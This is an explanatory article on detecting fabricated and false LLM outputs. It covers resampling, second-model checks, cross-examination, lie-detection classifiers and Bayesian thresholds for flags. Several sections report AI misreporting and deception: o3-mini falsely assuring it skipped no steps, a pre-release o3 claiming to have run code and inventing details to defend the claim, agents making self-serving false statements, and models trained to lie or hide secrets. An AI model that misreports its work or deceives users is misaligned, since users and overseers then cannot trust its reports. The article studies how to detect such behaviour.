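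They then tested several detectors on each kind of error separately. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, the set of science questions.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.79 | 0.92 |

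Semantic entropy went from the second-best detector to slightly worse than guessing. This follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error, which has no spread and therefore an entropy at or near zero. If every error scores exactly zero, an error can tie with a correct answer but never score higher. AUROC counts ties as half, so if a share q of the correct answers also scores zero, the AUROC is q/2. For example, if 92% of correct answers had no spread, the AUROC would be 0.46.

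Across four models and two datasets, the actual figures ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Two were above 0.5, which is possible because the detector's score also depends on sampling noise and the model's probabilities. A better formula for measuring spread would not fix this, because there is almost no spread.

The other rows are more informative because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't guarantee that those detectors will fail. The trained classifier reads the model's internal activity while the model processes the answer, yet it still did clearly worse on self-consistent errors. These errors apparently look more like correct answers inside the model, too.

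Whether an error counts as self-consistent depends partly on luck. An answer that a model gives 95% of the time has a 46% chance of appearing in all 15 samples. Taking more samples or raising the temperature would make some of these errors vary, but it would also make more of the correct answers vary.

Tan and colleagues don't know what causes self-consistent errors, but suggest misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training. Farquhar and colleagues add systematic mistakes in reasoning and lies that training rewarded. Deceptive answers needn't vary between samples, and Kuhn and colleagues warn that semantic entropy doesn't protect against deception.

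### Asking a second model

A second model may not share the errors that the first one repeats. Tan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, and Llama consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of them.

The second model would not necessarily have corrected the other 90.4%. It may have given a different wrong answer, or the same wrong answer in only some of its samples. If a question has only one correct answer, two different answers still show that at least one model is wrong, but not which. Llama-3.1-70B is also five times as large as Qwen2.5-14B, and two equally capable models might share more of their mistakes.

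Tan and colleagues gave the first model's answer to the second model and trained another classifier on the second model's internal activity. Combining the two classifiers raised the AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. They also tested several second models with Qwen2.5-7B, whose own classifier scored 0.825. Adding a model with 3 billion parameters from the same family raised the score to 0.836, and one of the same size from another family raised it to 0.845. Llama-3.1-70B raised it the most, to 0.879. The method requires access to the second model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong, so it doesn't suit someone using two commercial chatbots.

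Xue and colleagues use only the models' text. They sample ten answers from each of two models and measure how often the first model's answers imply the second's. With Llama-3-70B as the second model, this raised the AUROC by about 0.1 on two sets of questions and 0.07 on a third. Even a weaker second model could help.

If the first model has 7 billion parameters and the second has 70 billion, asking the second model every question costs ten times as much computing power as the original resampling. Xue and colleagues therefore divide the work into two stages:

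1. Resample the first model. If the answers agree closely, accept the original. If they disagree widely, flag it.
2. If the agreement is in between, sample the second model and decide by how well the two models agree.

With Llama-3-70B as the second model, this kept 95% of the improvement while making 13.5% to 28% fewer calls to that model, depending on the dataset. To keep 70% of the improvement, the second model had to answer only 40% to 49% of the questions.

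The method makes this saving by skipping the second model when the first stage's answers agree closely, so it accepts self-consistent errors, the kind a second model is most useful for catching. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that very consistent answers aren't guaranteed to be correct. When a mistake would have serious consequences, a checker should also send some or all of the consistent answers to the second model.

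### When models share their errors

A second model helps only if its errors differ from the first one's, and several large studies suggest that they often don't. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

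Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers found no public sign that the models were related.

Kim and colleagues' 60% and Tan and colleagues' 9.6% measure different things. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues started from one model's errors, including those that the second model didn't share. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates joint failure, the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is, from error agreement, the chance that they then give the same wrong answer. Suppose at least one of two models is wrong on 100 questions, both are wrong on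 40, and they give the same wrong answer on 24. Joint failure is 40% and error agreement is 60%, but the models disagree on 76 questions, so comparing their answers would expose most of the errors.

The question format matters too. A multiple-choice question allows only a few wrong answers, while Tan and colleagues let the models answer freely. Their criterion also required the second model to repeat the error in every sample.

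Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at how shared errors change as models improve. Raw agreement would be misleading here, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. The researchers therefore subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

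similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A comparison of 130 models took into account the probabilities that the models gave to each option. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them.

Similarity between models also affects how one judges another's answers. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. It marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, but on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges in the study favored models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. It is therefore safer to have the second model answer the question before it sees the first model's answer.

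Newer studies also find shared errors among the leading models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. If n judges are equally accurate and each pair has an error correlation of r, they are worth about

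n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. For the six leading models in the study, the average correlation over all pairs was 0.44, so they were worth only about 1.9.

The open-weight judges were less accurate on this test, so if one were used as the partner, more of its disagreements would have been its own mistakes. On a second set of comparisons, the leading models had little advantage in accuracy, but most of them still shared more of their errors than the open-weight judges did.

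*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The study attributes the gap to the shared errors, but weaker models outvoting better ones could also explain part of it.

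At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If each question has four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a correct answer 98.7% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence for the study's view that the models collectively know the answers. Someone who asked all 15 models would almost always have seen a correct answer, but would have had no way to tell which one it was.

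In forecasting, the overlap can be greater still. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (May 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster will be wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. Human forecasters' errors overlap for the same reason, but the study cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3.

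The more often two models make the same errors, the less a checker can trust an answer they agree on. Suppose the first model is right 90% of the time, and the second agrees with 90% of its correct answers. If the second model repeats 10% of the first one's errors, an answer they agree on has about a 1.2% chance of being wrong. If it repeats 40%, the chance is about 4.7%. Both are lower than the first model's 10% error rate, so asking a second model is worthwhile even when many errors overlap. But if both models learned a mistake from the same source, asking them again won't reveal it, and the checker needs outside evidence to find it.

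## Cross-examining the model about its claim

Resampling can't expose a wrong answer that a model gives every time, but a question about a detail sometimes can. A model that cites the same invented article in every sample may still name different authors for it, because it has to guess those too. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer into single claims, such as one date, one name or one reference.
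2. For each claim, list details that would be fixed if the claim were true. A real article has certain authors, a year and a journal.
3. Ask for each detail in a fresh session, meaning a new conversation that doesn't contain the earlier answer.
4. Compare the replies with the original claim and with each other.

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili et al., 2023) gives an example in which ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg in a list of politicians born in New York. When asked separately where each was born, it answered Chicago and Boston, contradicting its list.

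### Why the session should be fresh

A language model continues the text in front of it, so a mistake earlier in the conversation makes the same mistake more likely later. Dhuliawala and colleagues measured this effect with Llama 65B, an open model from 2023. They asked it to list members of a category, such as Mexican animated horror films. The model drafted an answer, wrote questions to check the draft, answered them and revised the draft. Without checking, only 12% of the names it listed were right. Checking raised this to 15% when the draft was in the model's context as it answered the questions, and to 22% when it answered each question separately without the draft.

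Open questions also worked better than yes/no questions, which reached only 19% under the same conditions. The researchers noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes/no question, whether or not it was right. "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" is therefore a better question than "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?"

Single questions are also easier for a model than long answers. On a simpler set of lists, which named people with a given profession born in a given city, 17% of the names were right, but the model answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. The best version of the method raised the share of right names to 36% by shortening the lists. The average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38, so the check removed about three quarters of the wrong names and a third of the right ones.

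Some chatbots carry information over from earlier conversations. A checker should switch that memory off, or the new session won't really be fresh.

### An invented reference

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, borrowed the idea of separate sessions from detectives, who question witnesses one at a time and compare their accounts. They had each of six models suggest 1,000 titles of computer science books and articles. GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and the other models invented more.

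For each title, the researchers asked the same model in three separate sessions who the authors were. The model rated the overlap between each pair of replies from 0% to 100%, and the researchers used the average as the title's score. For the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", one session named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai, another named Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff, and the overlap was zero. But when the researchers asked whether the paper existed, the model answered yes more than once.

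A checker can extend the method to other details. Suppose a model cites "Night Shifts and Kidney Stones in Long-Distance Drivers", a title invented for this example. The checker asks for the authors, the year and the journal three times each, starting a fresh session every time. The agreement between two replies is the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The last column shows the average agreement over the three pairs of replies to each question.

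| Detail | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Weber, Okafor | Weber, Lindqvist | Haddad, Moore | 0.11 |
| Year | 2014 | 2017 | 2014 | 0.33 |
| Journal | Occupational Medicine | Occupational Medicine | Occupational Medicine | 1.00 |

The overall average of 0.48 makes the reference look better than it should. Most of the score comes from the journal, which the model could have guessed from the title. If a model picks at random among k equally likely answers, three picks all match with probability 1/k². That is 25% for two plausible journals and 1% for ten plausible years. For author lists it is close to zero, unless the title suggests a particular author, so agreement on the authors should count the most.

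Agrawal and colleagues tested only the question about authors. They suggest also asking about the year and venue, but warn that a real paper can appear as a preprint, at a conference and in a journal in different years. Disagreement about the year therefore doesn't prove that the model invented the paper.

For GPT-4, asking about a reference's authors had an AUROC of 0.878, and asking ten times whether the reference existed did about as well, at 0.887. Asking about authors worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining both kinds of question worked best for every model.

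The method fails when an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors. They wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method can also give a genuine reference a low score when the paper is obscure, because a model may be able to produce the title but not the authors' names.

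### What a catalogue settles at once

A search for the exact title avoids most of these problems. Agrawal and colleagues used one to decide which titles were real, and when four computer scientists checked 100 of the results by hand, each agreed with at least 99. Searching was also cheaper, at 2.5 cents per search in 2023 prices, compared with about 7 cents per title to run all the question methods on GPT-4. The researchers say that publication indexes would detect invented references more accurately, but they wanted to learn whether a model holds information that could be used to detect its own inventions.

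A matching title doesn't confirm a citation, because a model can attach the wrong authors or year to a real title. A missing entry is strong evidence that a recent journal article doesn't exist, but the evidence is weaker for a local report or an old book, which the catalogue may not cover.

Web addresses are even easier to check. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten models and agents gave as sources. When a link was dead, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. A saved copy meant the link had once worked, and if there was none, they counted the link as invented. By this measure, 3% to 13% of the links were invented, depending on the system. The highest rate, 13.3%, came from a Google agent that writes long research reports, while the rate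 for OpenAI's equivalent was 3.5%.

Rao and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, partly because they left out pages that block automated visitors. But the true rates could also be lower, because the archive is incomplete and a real page that it never saved would count as invented once it disappeared.

The researchers then gave three models a tool that performs this check and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the paper also gives a figure of 1.8% for invented links in GPT-5.1's corrected answers. By the paper's definitions, every invented link is also dead, so this figure should be no higher than the 0.6% for dead links. The two figures may come from different ways of counting, but the improvement is large by either count.

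A model also has to act on the tool's results. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. A working link shows only that the page exists, so someone still has to compare the page with the claim.

### When one model examines another

A second model can question the first about claims that no catalogue covers. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), an examiner model questioned an examinee model about a claim the examinee had made. The examiner could ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds before judging the claim correct or incorrect. In most of the tests, the same model played both roles with different instructions. One examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, the examinee answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected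 the claim.

ChatGPT did best on PopQA, a set of factual questions, when it examined each claim three times and took a majority vote. It rejected 84% of the false claims, and 87% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking the model whether it was sure caught only 36% of the false claims. More than half of ChatGPT's claims on this set were false, which makes a figure as high as 87% easier to reach. These figures imply that ChatGPT also rejected about 15% of the true claims.

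In this study, the examinee could see its claim and earlier replies, so it wasn't answering in a fresh session. Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had supported it with other false answers. In one examination, a model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners. When the examiner asked for the number, the model repeated it and added that three edges meet at each corner.

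The model's answers give an octahedron eight corners with three edges at each. Every edge joins two corners, so that makes 8 × 3 / 2 = 12 edges. An octahedron has eight faces, and for any convex solid with flat faces, the corners minus the edges plus the faces must equal 2. Here they give 8 − 12 + 8 = 4, so the answers can't all be true. An octahedron has six corners, and the model was describing a cube. Collecting more details can let a checker apply more of the hard constraints from earlier sections.

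Dhuliawala and colleagues found that an explicit comparison step helped, even without a separate examiner. They had Llama 65B write biographies and used an automatic fact-checker to measure the share of facts that the checker's sources supported.

| Method | Supported facts |
|---|---|
| No checking | 55.9% |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8% |
| Questions answered separately | 63.7% |
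| Questions answered separately, then compared with the draft one by one | 71.4% |

With the last method, the biographies shrank from an average of 16.6 facts to 12.3. Unsupported facts fell from roughly 7.3 per biography to 3.5, and about half a supported fact was lost. The comparison step improved the results more than the separate sessions did, so a checker shouldn't just collect the new answers and leave the model to revise its text.

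*Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) tested for contradictions one sentence at a time. The software took a sentence from a model's description of a person or thing, removed one fact and asked the same model to write the sentence again, showing it the preceding sentences but not the original version. For example, ChatGPT first wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, and then that he was born in 1960. According to Wikipedia, he was born in 1957.

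The software produced a contradiction for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences and 15.7% of GPT-4's. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both versions were false, as in Freeman's case, so choosing the more plausible version would be a poor way to correct the text. Mündler and colleagues had the model delete the disputed detail instead, which left only the statement that Freeman was born in the United States.

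When ChatGPT judged whether pairs of its own sentences conflicted, it found 83% of the contradictions with a precision of 84%. Those figures don't count false statements that the model repeats, because repeating them creates no contradiction. The check used 79 times as many tokens as writing the original text but cost only about 4 cents per description. It can also test claims that a web search can't, since online text neither confirmed nor refuted 35.2% of the contradictory details.

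All three methods date from 2023, and their scores come from tests on models that made many more factual errors than current ones. The methods also miss false answers that agree with each other, and this weakness is less likely to have changed.

### Follow-up questions after a lie

A model may also make a false statement even when it has the right information. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines a lie as a false answer to a question that the model answers correctly under an ordinary prompt. If instructions in the first conversation caused the lie, asking again in a new conversation without them may produce the correct answer. But a customer can't remove the hidden instructions in a company's chatbot, and starting a new conversation doesn't remove habits learned in training.

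Asking a model whether it lied can't replace cross-examining it. GPT-3.5 maintained its lies in more than 80% of its replies to follow-up questions without being told to, and it never admitted a lie when asked "Did you just lie?" Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore asked 48 yes/no questions that had nothing to do with the lie. Some were about lying in general, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie, some were factual, and some had no right answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no.

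The researchers asked each question right after the suspected lie, recorded the reply, and reset the conversation to that point before asking the next. They then trained a simple classifier on GPT-3.5's lies and honest answers, using the pattern of the 48 replies that followed each one.

| Situation | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, told to lie, on new topics | above 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5, told to lie about one topic only | 0.98 |
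| Four versions of GPT-3 trained to lie | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 in a role with a reason to lie, such as selling unhealthy dogs | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5 agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.42 |

The last result is worse than guessing, but it rose to 0.74 when the classifier used the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead of the model's replies.

The classifier's scores closely followed how likely the model was to lie in its next answers, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.96. The classifier seems to detect a model's tendency to lie in a conversation more than it detects a particular lie. It gave high scores to models that had instructions to lie but hadn't yet lied. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with false ones, the scores stayed low. The method therefore doesn't help a checker find honest mistakes, which require the other kinds of question.

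The UK AI Security Institute retested the method on newer models in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), using 50 unrelated questions and training a new classifier for each model. The AUROC was 0.93 when instructions told the models to lie, but it fell to 0.62 on models trained to hide something. Training wasn't the only reason for the drop, because the method also did poorly when a model was instructed, rather than trained, to keep one of the same secrets. The method apparently works on some kinds of lying and not on others.

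One of those secrets was the user's gender. A model trained to believe that the user was a woman denied having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. But when asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "je suis allée", the form a woman would use. Like the question about a paper's authors, the request drew on the information without mentioning the claim. French forces the writer to choose a form, so one translation would prove little, and a checker would need to see the same choice in many different tasks. In the two versions of this experiment, the trained belief appeared about 60% and 78% of the time across a set of such tasks, sometimes only in the reasoning the model wrote before its answer.

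### What settles a claim that the model defends

Halstead and Westover describe a case in which more questions would have helped little. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to factor 6,340,427. The model consistently failed to find any factors, yet it often assured the user that it had skipped no steps. Multiplying 1,861 by 3,407 gives 6,340,427, so a complete and correct search would have found those factors. The model must have either skipped steps or made a mistake in one, but the multiplication doesn't show which. In one conversation, a summary of the model's reasoning suggested that it had noticed it was skipping steps and decided to tell the user the opposite.

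In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported a similar pattern in a pre-release version of o3, a more capable OpenAI model. The model claimed to have run code, although it had no tool to run it, and when users questioned the claim, it invented more details to justify it. Knowing which tools the model had showed that the claim was false. The model's replies could make the claim more or less believable but couldn't establish whether any code had run.

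### What the answers don't reveal about intent

A model that gives a false answer in one conversation and the right answer in another had access to the right information at least some of the time, but it didn't necessarily mean to mislead anyone. For this reason, Pacchiardi and colleagues use a definition that leaves out intent, a term they note has no clear meaning for a language model.

Even a model's beliefs are hard to establish. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might say it by reflex without believing anything. In seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, they found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. One of their own models invents academic citations on purpose when it answers questions about AI safety. A user who looked up one of those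 citations would find that it doesn't exist, but the same would be true if the model had made an honest mistake.

Role-play makes it harder to decide whether a false claim is a lie. A model that a user has told to be a conspiracy theorist might claim that the Moon landing was faked. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count this claim as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Cooney and colleagues think a model in this role may sincerely adopt the false belief, in which case it isn't lying.

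Access to a model's internal activity hasn't resolved this. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight classifiers designed to detect truth or deception from that activity, and each failed at least one of three tests of whether it confused truth with something else. In one test, the instructions required square brackets, but the right answer was in round brackets and the wrong answer in square ones. Some classifiers responded to whether the model had followed the instruction rather than whether the answer was true.

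The clearest evidence that a model meant to mislead is a plan to do so in its written reasoning. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, an article about falsehoods told by AI agents, reports that such plans occur but are rare. More often, agents make false statements that happen to serve their own interests. Even a written plan isn't conclusive, because the written reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer. A checker can report that a statement was false, that the model gave a different answer elsewhere and that it defended the claim when questioned, but should leave the motive open unless there is separate evidence for it.

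## Deciding what a warning is worth

Every kind of check flags some sound outputs. The chance that a flagged output is a fabrication depends on the check's error rates and on how common fabrications are among the outputs checked.

### One detector in two settings

Take a hypothetical detector that catches 95% of fabrications and wrongly flags 5% of sound items. Suppose a publisher uses it to find biomedical papers with invented references. In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to The Lancet, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reported that 1 in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited at least one work that doesn't exist. At that rate, 100 of 27,700 papers contain a fabricated reference. The detector flags 95 of them, along with 5% of the other 27,600 papers, or 1,380. The share of flags that are correct is

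95 / (95 + 1,380) ≈ 6%

Now suppose someone runs the same detector on claims in AI-written papers, where FabScore labeled 21.2% of claims fabricated. Of 1,000 claims, 212 are fabricated and the detector flags about 201 of them. It also flags about 39 of the 788 sound claims, so the share of correct flags is

201 / (201 + 39) ≈ 84%

Bayes' rule gives the same results in a form that is easier to extend:

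odds after a flag = odds before × (share of fabrications flagged / share of sound items flagged)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, here 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. In the first setting, a flag raises the odds of fabrication from 1:276 to 19:276. In the second, it raises them from 212:788 to 4,028:788. The flag is equally strong evidence in both settings. With this detector, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than 5% of the items are fabricated.

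The detector passes 5% of fabrications and 95% of sound items, so a pass divides the odds of fabrication by 19. In the second setting, a claim that passes still has a 1.4% chance of being fabricated.

### Papers or single references

The 1 in 277 figure is a rate for papers, and the rate for individual references is much lower. Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references from about 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They classified 4,046 as fabricated, or about 1 in 24,000.

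The papers had an average of 39 checkable references. If the hypothetical detector judged each reference separately, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in 86% (1 − 0.95³⁹) of papers with 39 sound references. To keep false alarms to 5% of those papers, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 760 references.

The audit's software did far better than that by applying several filters. It compared each reference with the catalogue record for its identifier, removed mismatches caused by faulty text extraction, and had a language model screen the rest. It then searched four databases for the remaining titles. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 flagged entries and found that 91% had been flagged correctly. If that rate holds for all 4,046, about 360 were false alarms, or fewer than four per million references checked.

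Each filter can also discard fabricated references, and the researchers didn't estimate how many they missed. They excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, mostly websites, books and reports. The true share of affected papers is therefore probably higher than 1 in 277, although false alarms inflate that figure. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organization that publishes medical reviews, objected that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods.

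The fabrication rate also depends on the year and the type of paper. In 2023 only 1 in 2,828 papers had a fabricated reference, so the same flag would have been right less than 1% of the time. The fabrication rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

### What a second check adds

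If a second check has the same error rates and is independent of the first, a second flag multiplies the odds by 19 again. For the papers from early 2026, the odds become 361 to 276, a probability of about 57%.

| Items checked | Share fabricated | After one flag | After two independent flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 0.7% | 11% |
| Papers from 2025 | 1 in 458 | 4% | 44% |
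| Papers from early 2026 | 1 in 277 | 6% | 57% |
| Claims in AI-written papers | 21.2% | 84% | 99% |

The publisher can run the second check on only the 1,475 papers that the first check flagged, which would leave about 90 correct flags and 69 false alarms. But the two checks together miss about 10 of the 100 affected papers, compared with 5 for the first check alone.

If the second check passes an item that the first one flagged, the odds return to where they started. A checker therefore has to count passes as well as flags. With ten independent checks, 40% of sound items will fail at least one.

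If two checks always flag the same references, the second adds no evidence. Suppose both look up references in the same catalogue, which lacks a certain old book. Both will flag the book. Because the second flag was certain once the first had appeared, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 6%. Asking two language models can have a similar problem, since leading models share many of their errors.

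A checker can test for dependence by running both checks on references that a librarian has confirmed and on others that have been deliberately altered to serve as fabrications. The checker should examine the two groups separately, because even independent checks will tend to agree on a mixed sample, since both respond to fabrications.

Suppose each check wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 sound items. If the checks are independent, they should share about 2.5 false alarms (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05), and an overlap of eight or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If the overlap is 20, the second check repeats 40% of the first one's false alarms. If it also confirms 95% of the fabrications that the first one caught, the second flag's likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, and two flags raise the probability of fabrication from 6% to only 14%.

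A small sample can't rule out dependence between the checks. With 100 sound items, independent checks would share 0.25 false alarms on average, so finding none is only weak evidence that they are independent. Altered references can also be easier to catch than ones a model invents, which would make both checks look better than they are.

### Estimating the rate from one's own sample

The best way to estimate the starting rate is usually to check a random sample of the outputs in question thoroughly against records or sources. In the earlier example of 30 fabrications among 200 outputs, the estimate of 15% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, which is accurate enough for most purposes. A flag from the hypothetical detector would be right 68% of the time if the true rate were 10%, and 83% of the time if it were 20%.

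Measuring the rate of rare fabrications takes a larger sample. If the rate is 1 in 277, a sample of 200 has a 49% chance of containing none. Finding none in 200 shows only that the rate is probably below 1.5%, so as many as about 22% of flags could still be correct.

The share of outputs that a detector flags can't stand in for the fabrication rate. In the first setting it flags 5.3% of papers, nearly all of them sound. If its error rates are known, the true rate is

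(share flagged − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05)

If the check flags 14%, the estimated fabrication rate is 10%. When fabrications are rare, the flag rate and the false alarm rate in the numerator are almost equal, so a small error in the false alarm rate makes the estimate badly wrong.

### Reading a published hallucination rate

Someone who can't audit a sample may turn to published tests. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a set of 6,000 hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no search tools, and their instructions tell them that not answering is better than answering wrongly. The test's "hallucination rate" is

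wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not answered)

The denominator excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that when the model failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one half of the time, not that half of all its answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version from the same testing firm, keeps this definition but drops questions that had become too easy.

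The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is the published rate times the share it didn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a rate of 11% and an accuracy of 58%, so the model was wrong on 0.11 × 42%, or about 5%, of all questions. The table's last column leaves out unanswered questions and partly correct answers.

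| Model, October 2026 | Correct | Published rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy follows from its net score of 48, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it guessed much more often on the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

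In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Only one model was more accurate than Astra, so Astra was presumably at least as accurate as Claude Opus 5.5. If so, Astra was wrong on at most about 21% of all questions.

These rates are a poor starting point for a different task. A model should make fewer errors when it has a search tool and easier questions, and may make more when the user insists on an answer. The rates also change quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra had reduced OpenAI's rate from 92% to 51%. Two months later, the rate rose to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra, though on the revised set of questions.

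### What theory predicts

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derived the link between errors and facts seen only once in training, using an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If someone catches 100 butterflies and 12 belong to species that appear only once in the catch, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 12%.

The same reasoning applies to facts in a training text. If 12% of the statements of some kind appear only once, about 12% of future statements of that kind will be facts that the text didn't contain. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things occur, will also produce unseen statements about 12% of the time. But it has no way to distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of those statements will be false. In simplified form, the bound is

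hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

The bound applies only to models that have just been pretrained and to facts that follow no pattern. Later training can lower the rate, but it makes the model less well calibrated.

References follow no pattern either, but Kalai and Vempala expect most published titles to appear several times in the training text, so their theory doesn't predict that models will invent references. Models still do, perhaps because they can't store every title. The theory can help a checker decide which facts to suspect first, such as the birth date of an obscure person, but it doesn't give a number to use in Bayes' rule.

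The second part of the explanation, that grading rewards guesses, suggests that the fabrication rate also depends on how much a model has learned to guess. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. A model that has a probability p of being right then expects to score

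p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. For a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, although the paper misprints it as 2. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which tests open models under such rules, includes an equivalent version in which "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and a wrong answer earns nothing.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests systems that answer questions from a collection of documents and deducts 4 points for each wrong answer, so guessing raises a system's expected score only when its confidence is above 80%. It leaves the penalty out of the systems' instructions because it measures how they behave as sold. A checker measuring a fabrication rate should likewise use the instructions that users will give.

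### Choosing a threshold by cost

The same arithmetic shows when to act on a warning. Let F be the cost of acting against a sound output and M the cost of letting a fabrication through. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of fabrication is greater than

F / (F + M)

If missing a fabrication is 100 times as bad as spending the effort to look up a reference, the threshold for looking it up is about 1%. A single flag on a paper from early 2026, at 6%, easily justifies the lookup. If rejecting an honest paper is nine times as bad as publishing one with an invented reference, the threshold for rejection is 90%, and even two independent flags don't reach it.

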